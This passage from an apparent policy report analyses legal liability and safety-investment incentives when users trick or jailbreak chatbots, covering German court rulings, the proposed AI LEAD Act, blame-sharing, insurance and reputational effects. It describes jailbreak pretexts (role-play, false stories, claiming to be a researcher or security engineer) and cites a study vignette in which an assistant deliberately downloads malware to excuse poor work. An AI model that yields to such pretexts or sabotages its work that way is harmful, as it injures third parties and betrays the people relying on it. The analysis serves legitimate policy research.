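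If the user who jailbreaks a system is the one who gets hurt, he is the "injured person", and his fault may reduce or eliminate the award. A European company could therefore still use the misuse defence in a case like Raine, but not in one where the user attacked a stranger.

### German courts on who is speaking

In LG München I (2026), Munich's regional court barred Google on 28 May from repeating false statements in its AI-generated search summaries, which had linked a publishing house to scams and subscription traps. Google argued that users know not to trust AI blindly and can follow the links to check what it tells them. The court replied that a speaker remains liable for a false statement even if further research would disprove it.

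Nobody had manipulated the system, but the search was leading because it combined the publisher's name with the German word for "scam". According to SKW Schwarz's *When AI Answers Are No Longer Privileged* (2026), Google's own autocomplete had suggested the word. The court held that the problem was the answer Google's system had composed, not the question. None of the linked pages connected the publisher to the dubious firms named in the summaries.

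German case law does not go as far as Vetrugno (2026) suggests. *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* describes German courts as converging on the view that a company is responsible for whatever its generative system tells the public. The Munich judgment is a preliminary injunction that awards no damages, and Google told reporters that it planned to appeal, according to Xpert.Digital. Four days after that judgment, a Berlin court declined to treat AI summaries as Google's own use of perfume trademarks. The summaries named branded perfumes alongside cheap imitations and largely repeated what the search results already contained.

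An earlier judgment from the same Munich court is closer to jailbreaking and more favorable to companies. GEMA, a German music rights society, sued OpenAI because ChatGPT reproduced the lyrics of well-known songs. In *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (LG München I, 2025), the court held OpenAI responsible for the copies because the company controlled the models that produced them. But it added that this control might pass to a user who provokes an output.

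The court found that GEMA's lawyers had not provoked the chatbots' output, because they had used simple prompts such as asking for a song's lyrics. It reached this conclusion even though the lawyers had set up some of the chatbots as "experts" on lyrics and switched off web search. A user who lies to a chatbot until it complies has a much weaker claim to have used a simple prompt.

Courts probably shouldn't extend this reasoning to the burst pipes, where the man's trick might then excuse the company entirely, the reverse of what the EU directive provides. The copyright question was who had made the copy, and it makes sense that a user who works hard for a copy is the one making it. The woman's complaint is that the company failed to prevent damage, so the man's effort matters only if it made the damage harder to prevent. The court's remark also concerned a point it did not have to decide,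 and the case went to appeal.

### Bills that would widen or narrow liability

Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. PolicySoup's *AI LEAD Act* lists it as referred to the Senate Judiciary Committee, and there is no sign it has moved since. It will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current session ends in early January 2027.

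The *AI LEAD Act*, a U.S. Senate bill, deals with misuse more directly than the EU directive does. It would make a developer liable, even one that had taken all possible care, if its system was defective and unreasonably dangerous when "used or misused in a reasonably foreseeable manner". The bill also covers financial injury, so the woman could sue if the man had defrauded her instead of damaging her pipes.

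The man would be liable too, because the bill counts anyone who uses an AI system for personal purposes as a deployer, and a deployer who intentionally misuses a system is liable as if he had developed it. The company might argue that his jailbreak was a "substantial modification", because the bill protects developers from strict liability for harm caused solely by such a change. This argument should fail if the company could reasonably have anticipated the jailbreak. It is also weak because telling a chatbot a false story hardly changes the product.

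How much the company would owe is unclear. When both parties contributed, each may be "jointly and severally liable" for "the portion of harm caused by that person's conduct". Joint and several liability normally means liability for the whole loss, so the two halves of this rule conflict. On one reading the company owes $25,000, and on the other it owes $95,000. (Both figures assume that a state rule still deducts 5% for the password, since the bill has no rule on the victim's own fault.)

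The bill would also stop companies from using their terms of service to waive rights or rule out courts. A clause like the one xAI relied on when it sued Ashley St. Clair in Texas might then be unenforceable.

In *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims* (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, 2025), Hawley compares AI to a defective toy car that breaks and injures a child. The comparison suits a chatbot that fails by itself, but it does less to justify making a developer pay for what a criminal did with its product. The word "misused" covers that second case too, which is harder to defend.

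Other proposals, such as a 2026 Illinois bill, would shield developers from some liability. How a shield would affect manipulation cases depends on its conditions. A 2005 federal law bars most lawsuits against gun makers over crimes that other people commit with their guns. If a legislature gave AI companies the same protection, the man's crime would defeat the woman's claim even if the company had known about his trick for months. A shield that protected only companies with adequate safeguards would harm victims much less, because a careful company often already has a good defence to a negligence claim. Polls suggest that most Americans would oppose a broad shield.

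### Where the rules match people's intuitions

The table compares what the company could owe for the burst pipes and whether the man's lie would help it.

| Rule | Most the company could owe | Does the man's lie reduce it? |
|---|---|---|
| California law, with AB 316 | $95,000 | Only if it shows that the company was not at fault |
| Colorado's 2026 law | Nothing under this law | The law does not cover the case |
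| EU directive | $95,000, or $100,000 if the court ignores the password | No, if the chatbot was defective |
| AI LEAD Act, if passed | $25,000 or $95,000 | Depends on how courts read the rule on joint fault |

The EU directive and joint and several liability both hold two parties fully liable for the same loss. This fits the bank-hacking experiments, in which heavy blame for the developer did not reduce blame for the criminal user. A rule under which each defendant pays only its own share is closer to the studies in which people divide 100% of the blame.

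Some mock jurors assigned part of the fault to the AI system itself. California's AB 316 forbids a company to ask for that, but it doesn't specify who should bear that fault instead, so it does not prevent blame leakage.

Colorado's test matches the experimental results poorly. The developer in the bank story never intended anyone to use its system to rob a bank, but participants still blamed it heavily. People seem to care about what a company knew and could have prevented, and the product's marketed purpose is at most part of that.

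The EU directive and the AI LEAD Act can be stricter on companies than the path model of blame. Under that model, a company that took every reasonable precaution deserves little blame, but either law could still hold it liable if its product was not safe enough.

The Munich ruling on search summaries is harder to classify because the publisher had no way to make strangers check what they read about it. The argument that people should check has some appeal when someone ignores a warning and gets hurt, as in the weight-loss lawsuit that mock jurors judged.

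### The case for letting the law depart

Blame is a judgment about what people deserve, while liability also determines who bears the loss. If the man cannot pay his $70,000, it falls either on a woman who forgot to change a password or on a company that did not block a known trick. An earlier survey by Lima and others, which Nguyen and colleagues cite, suggests that many people separate blame from payment. Respondents held both developers and users responsible for harm that machines caused, but expected developers to pay more.

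Intuitions about blame are also inconsistent. Some mock jurors divided the fault for a leaked novel identically at first, but disagreed widely about the company's share once they could no longer blame the AI system. If each defendant paid only its own share, the novelist's compensation from the company would depend heavily on which jurors heard his case. Joint and several liability makes it depend much less on the choice of jurors.

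The main objection to joint and several liability is that it can be unfair to the company. A company that is 5% at fault can owe 95% of the loss, which is hard to justify just because it has more money. Jurors may already be stricter with companies. Nguyen and colleagues cite research by Hans in which jurors held corporations to a higher standard of conduct than individuals, though the same jurors were suspicious of people who claimed to be injured. A legislature could partly address this objection by exempting defendants with only a small share of the fault from the rule.

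The case for departing is strongest when the company was careless and the user cannot pay, because otherwise the loss falls on someone who did little or nothing wrong. It is much weaker when the company was careful and the user tried a trick that nobody had seen before. Strict liability can still be defended in that situation as a kind of insurance that the company pays for and all its users fund through prices. But a legislature that chooses it should acknowledge that the company did nothing blameworthy, and must decide how new a trick has to be before the company is excused. The EU directive leaves that decision to the courts.

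## What the division of blame does to a company's reasons to pay for safety

Rules about who pays for the harm from a jailbreak also affect what a company does to prevent one. A company that expects to pay for most of the harm has more reason to build better safeguards than one that can leave its users to pay. This reasoning rests on assumptions about courts, customers and insurers, and researchers have tested only some of them.

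### A worked example

Suppose that people who trick a company's chatbot cause $10 million of harm in an average year. A better safeguard would cost the company $2 million a year and cut the harm to $4 million. (These numbers are invented.)

For society as a whole, the safeguard is worth buying, since it prevents $6 million of harm for $2 million. But the company will compare that cost only with the part of the $6 million that it would have paid itself.

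| Company's share of the harm | What the safeguard saves it | Does it buy? |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $6 million | Yes |
| 60% | $3.6 million | Yes |
| One third | $2 million | Breaks even |
| 25% | $1.5 million | No |
| 0% | Nothing | No |

The break-even share is the cost of the safeguard divided by the harm it prevents, here 2/6, or one third. A company whose share fell from 90% to 40% would still buy this safeguard, but one whose share fell from 35% to 30% would not. Real companies choose among many safeguards with different break-even shares, so almost any drop in the share they expect to pay will make some safeguards not worth buying.

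Jurors can easily assign the company a share of fault above or below the level at which the safeguard is worth its cost. In the leaked novel case, one mock juror gave the company 55% of the fault and another gave it 30%. A company that expected jurors like the second would not pay for the safeguard.

### Why a share of the blame is not a share of the cost

The table lists shares of the cost, which can be quite different from a company's share of the blame. If the user has no money, a company that is 25% at fault may still pay only 25% of the cost, but under joint and several liability it also pays the user's part. The safeguard then saves the company $6 million instead of $1.5 million.

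Many victims never sue, perhaps because they don't know which chatbot wrote the threats they received. If courts would put 60% of the fault on the company but only half of the harm reached a court, the company would pay for 30% of the harm. Spending on safety would then save it $1.8 million, which is too little to justify the expense.

Fines and lost customers, by contrast, give a company more reason to pay for safety. If the safeguard also saved the company $1 million a year in these costs, the company would come out $500,000 ahead even if it paid for only 25% of the harm.

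A safeguard that stops liars will also turn away some novelists and security engineers who have honest reasons for asking. If those refusals lose the company $2 million a year in business, the safeguard's total cost rises to $4 million. The company then breaks even only if it pays for two thirds of the harm, so a company that pays for 60% no longer buys the safeguard. Delaying a release can be costly too. When Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026, it told investors that holding back a model for more testing could hurt its competitive position, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026).

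### Blaming only the users, or only the company

If users bear all of the cost, the safeguard saves the company nothing. The harm then stays at $10 million unless fear of blame changes users' behaviour. That fear might deter someone who is easy to identify and has something to lose. It will do less to deter an anonymous user, and it cannot deter someone who does not realise he is bypassing a safeguard. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a paper on AI models that anyone can download, cites findings that well-meaning users sometimes bypass safeguards by accident.

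Blaming only the company also has a drawback, because someone who can recover the whole loss from it has less reason to take precautions such as changing a factory password. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) takes the general principle from Steven Shavell's economic analysis of accident law: when several parties can each reduce a harm, a rule that leaves any of them with nothing to lose encourages that party to take too little care. How much this matters for chatbots is an open question, since people have other reasons to avoid being hurt.

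Products could also become too restrictive. Imagine a second, stricter filter that prevents another $1 million of harm and costs the company $700,000, but refuses honest requests worth $2 million to users. A company that pays for all the harm gains $300,000 by adding the filter, although everyone together loses $1.7 million. A company that pays for 60% of the harm leaves it out. (This assumes that frustrated users have no better chatbot to switch to.)

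Society does not have to choose one side, because it can prosecute the user and still make the company pay.

Accepting "the user tricked it" as an excuse need not weaken the company's incentive either, if the excuse covers only tricks the company could not have stopped. Suppose the $6 million of harm that the first safeguard prevents comes from known tricks, and the other $4 million comes from new ones. A company that must pay for all the harm from known tricks and none from new ones still saves $6 million by buying the safeguard, but it has less reason to look for new tricks before its users find them.

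### Which tricks a company should expect

A company that is excused only for failing to stop new tricks gets little protection if most users rely on obvious ones. Guo, Venkit and colleagues (2024), in *Hey GPT, Can You be More Racist?*, studied a 2023 contest at Penn State University in which 52 people submitted 75 prompts that had drawn biased answers from AI systems. They retested 66 of the prompts on nine language models and counted 53 as reproducible.

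Their standard was lenient. A free-text prompt counted if any of the nine models gave even one biased answer. A prompt that made the model choose between two options, such as a younger and an older job candidate, counted if any model picked the same option more than 70% of the time.

In interviews, nine contestants described a total of seven strategies. Several are familiar from jailbreaks, such as giving the model a role to play, feeding it false information or claiming to be doing research. "It buys that argument," one contestant said of the research claim. Other strategies involved no trick. One contestant asked for ten love stories and noticed how poorly they represented gay couples.

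Penn State's own article, *Lay intuition as effective at jailbreaking AI chatbots as technical methods*, goes further than the evidence. It reports that ordinary users' prompts worked as well as experts' technical methods, such as computed strings of random characters. But the experiments in the paper's main text didn't compare the contestants' prompts with any technical attack. They show that people can get biased answers without technical methods, which is enough to matter for foreseeability.

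If an amateur thought of the research pretext in 2023, a company can hardly call it unforeseeable now. The man who said he was a security engineer testing his own house used much the same trick. A company can more plausibly say it was surprised when an expert computes a new string of characters that defeats its safeguard, though it should know by now that such attacks exist.

The contest is weaker evidence of how often these pretexts succeed against stronger safeguards. Bias can appear in an answer to an innocent question, whereas companies train chatbots specifically to refuse requests to write malicious software or threats. In addition, all the contestants worked or studied at a university.

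### When one company builds the model and another pays for the harm

In the worked example, the company that could build the safeguard also pays for the harm. Often these are different firms, as when a travel agency runs a customer-service chatbot on a model it rents. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, analyses this arrangement mathematically, with one model provider and several competing firms. Events happen in four stages:

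1. The provider decides how much safety training to give its model.
2. It bargains with each firm over the price of access.
3. Each firm decides how much safety training to add.
4. The firms compete for customers.

Only the firms bear the losses when the chatbot misbehaves. The provider profits from safety because firms will pay more for a safer model, but it gets only part of what they gain. If both sides have equal bargaining power and the firms pay by subscription, the provider gets half of that gain.

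With the invented numbers, firms that pay for 60% of the harm would together save $3.6 million from the provider's safeguard. The provider would receive $1.8 million of that, so it would not spend the $2 million that the safeguard costs. The firms would gain by sharing the cost of the safeguard, but bargaining one at a time doesn't lead them to do so.

Nguyen and colleagues asked mock jurors only about the deployer, reasoning that companies can share a loss by contract. Tsoy's analysis complicates this reasoning, because even when the companies bargain, the developer may spend too little on preventing the loss.

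Higher penalties increase safety training, but less than proportionally. If doubling the training would halve the number of accidents, Tsoy's formula implies that doubling the penalty leads to about 41% more training and 29% fewer accidents, as long as the firms are adding some training of their own. Halving the penalty would cut training by 29% and raise accidents by 41%. The analysis doesn't include users who trick the chatbot, but if courts and customers accepted manipulation as an excuse, the effect would be similar to reducing the penalty.

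These results are theoretical and depend on their assumptions. In an earlier model by Laufer and others, which Tsoy discusses, weak safety rules can reduce spending on safety, but in Tsoy's model they never do. Tsoy also assumes perfect enforcement and leaves out catastrophic harm.

### Customers who hear about a failure

A company can suffer for a failure even if nobody sues. Srinivasan and Abi (2021), in *When Algorithms Fail*, tested how people react to a brand after a mistake by an algorithm or an employee. In a preliminary study, 403 people read about an investment firm. Its average rating was 5.55 when its algorithms worked well and 4.55 when an algorithm's mistake had cost customers money. For a firm that relied on employees, the ratings were 5.31 and 3.63. (The paper reports no significant overall effect of the mistakes, but this is hard to reconcile with such large differences.)

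People therefore thought less of the brand in both cases, but the drop was smaller when an algorithm was at fault. Srinivasan and Abi attribute the difference to people seeing less of a mind in an algorithm and holding it less responsible. The difference disappeared when the algorithm had a human name, "Charles", or when participants read that it learned from past data.

| Measure after the mistake | Ordinary algorithm | Named or learning algorithm | Employee |
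|---|---|---|---|
| Rating of an investment firm (named) | 4.25 | 3.74 | 3.63 |
| Donation through that firm, out of 500 cents (named) | 205 | 160 | 157 |
| Rating of Twitter (learning) | 4.76 | 4.21 | 4.20 |

The investment-firm experiment had 372 participants and the Twitter experiment had 310. The donations would come out of a $5 bonus that 20 randomly chosen participants received, so they are somewhat better evidence of how people behave than ratings are.

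Most modern chatbots have names and learn from data, so their makers should not count on the leniency that people show towards ordinary algorithms. The results also give companies another reason to doubt that a humanlike AI will protect them from blame, since naming the algorithm made people think worse of the firm. In *Sorry, Siri*, Brooks reports that Srinivasan advises companies with named, humanlike programs to be more vigilant about preventing errors.

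Safeguards may also help a company's reputation when they fail. *When Algorithms Go Bad* (2021), the two researchers' summary of the research, reports that consumers react less negatively when technology supervises the algorithm, and it advises companies to publicise such supervision. In the worked example, that would be an extra benefit of buying the safeguard. But the benefit comes from safeguards that customers have heard of, which may not be the ones that work best.

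No one tricked the system or the employee into making any of these mistakes. Customers might forgive a company more readily if a stranger had tricked its chatbot, but the experiments cannot show by how much.

### Damage to other companies

Some of the reputational damage falls on companies that did nothing wrong. In *The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2024), 720 people read about a workplace assistant, either a chatbot or a human. In one version, the assistant deliberately downloaded malicious software to have an excuse for falling behind. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how likely such assistants in general were to behave immorally. The bad behaviour raised the average from 2.7 to 3.9 for chatbots and from 2.7 to 3.5 for human assistants, but the difference between these increases was not statistically significant.

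In a second experiment, with 684 people, the assistant was named Ezal and was either an AI or a human. Participants judged both AIs and humans in general. Ezal's misconduct worsened opinions of AIs when Ezal was an AI, but did not worsen opinions of humans when Ezal was human. That is not very surprising, because everyone knows many humans. *Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) reports a similar pattern in 13 studies with 3,724 people. Participants generalised more broadly from failures of AI in government than from human failures.

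If these attitudes affect sales, a company that skips a safeguard has less reason to buy it, because its competitors bear part of the lost sales from any resulting scandal. This also gives careful companies a reason to want rules that bind everyone. Anthropic seems aware of the danger. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that the company told investors a serious incident at any leading AI company could harm its own business through public backlash and new regulation.

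### What insurance does to the incentive

Insurance can weaken a company's reason to prevent harm or leave it intact, depending on how the insurer sets the premium. Suppose the company in the example is liable for 60% of the harm and fully insured. If its premium is the same with or without the safeguard, the company saves nothing by buying it. If the insurer lowers the premium by the $3.6 million it expects to save, the company will buy the safeguard.

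Insurers are considering a third approach, refusing to cover AI at all. Carrier Management (2026) describes three standard exclusions for generative AI that insurers can add to general liability policies. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage and "personal and advertising injury". The insurer Berkley has an "absolute" AI exclusion for other policies, including those that protect directors and officers.

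The standard insurance exclusions apply to harm arising from generative AI, according to a paraphrase by the firm behind them, with no exception for harm that began with a user's trick. A business whose policy has such an exclusion would have to pay for its share of the harm itself, which restores its incentive to buy safeguards. But if the business is small, its victims may collect less, and a company that cannot pay for a disaster has less reason to prevent one. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic has warned that even the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a severe AI incident.

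The exclusions are evidence that insurers fear claims over AI, but weaker evidence that they have paid them. A lawyer told Carrier Management that more insurers were asking state regulators to approve the exclusions, but it was too early to know how many would use them. Reinsurance News quotes analysts at Evercore ISI who had seen no insurance claims over harmful output from language models. Some insurers may instead cover AI for a higher premium, which would give companies a reason to invest in safety if the price depended on their safeguards.

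### Whether blame has changed what companies spend

No published study appears to show that public blame has led an AI company to spend more on safety. X restricted Grok's image tool within weeks of the undressing scandal, but governments were also threatening action, so the effect of public anger cannot be isolated. Restricting a feature may also cost much less than building a safeguard that resists determined users.

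Companies do at least tell investors that misuse could cost them money. Anthropic devoted 93 of its filing's 335 pages to risks, and Ortutay quotes its warning that it could suffer "if our model guardrails or safeguards fail to prevent such misuse". SpaceX mentioned in its prospectus that images made by Grok might cause "user or advertiser backlash", according to Gizmodo's *Anthropic Is Reportedly Being Upfront With Would-Be Investors About AI Backlash*. But companies have to disclose such risks, and doing so does not commit them to spending money on safety.

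These documents also cover only the risks to the company. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that the filing contains little about the risks to everyone else. In the worked example, a company that pays for 25% of the harm could describe its own risk accurately and leave out the other 75%.

Researchers could look for an effect of blame on safety spending by tracking how quickly a company fixes known jailbreaks, or how many people it employs on safeguards, before and after a scandal. They would need other companies for comparison, but rivals would be an imperfect choice. If people judge all AIs by the actions of one, a scandal may lead the company's competitors to spend more on safety too, which would make the effect of blame look smaller than it was.
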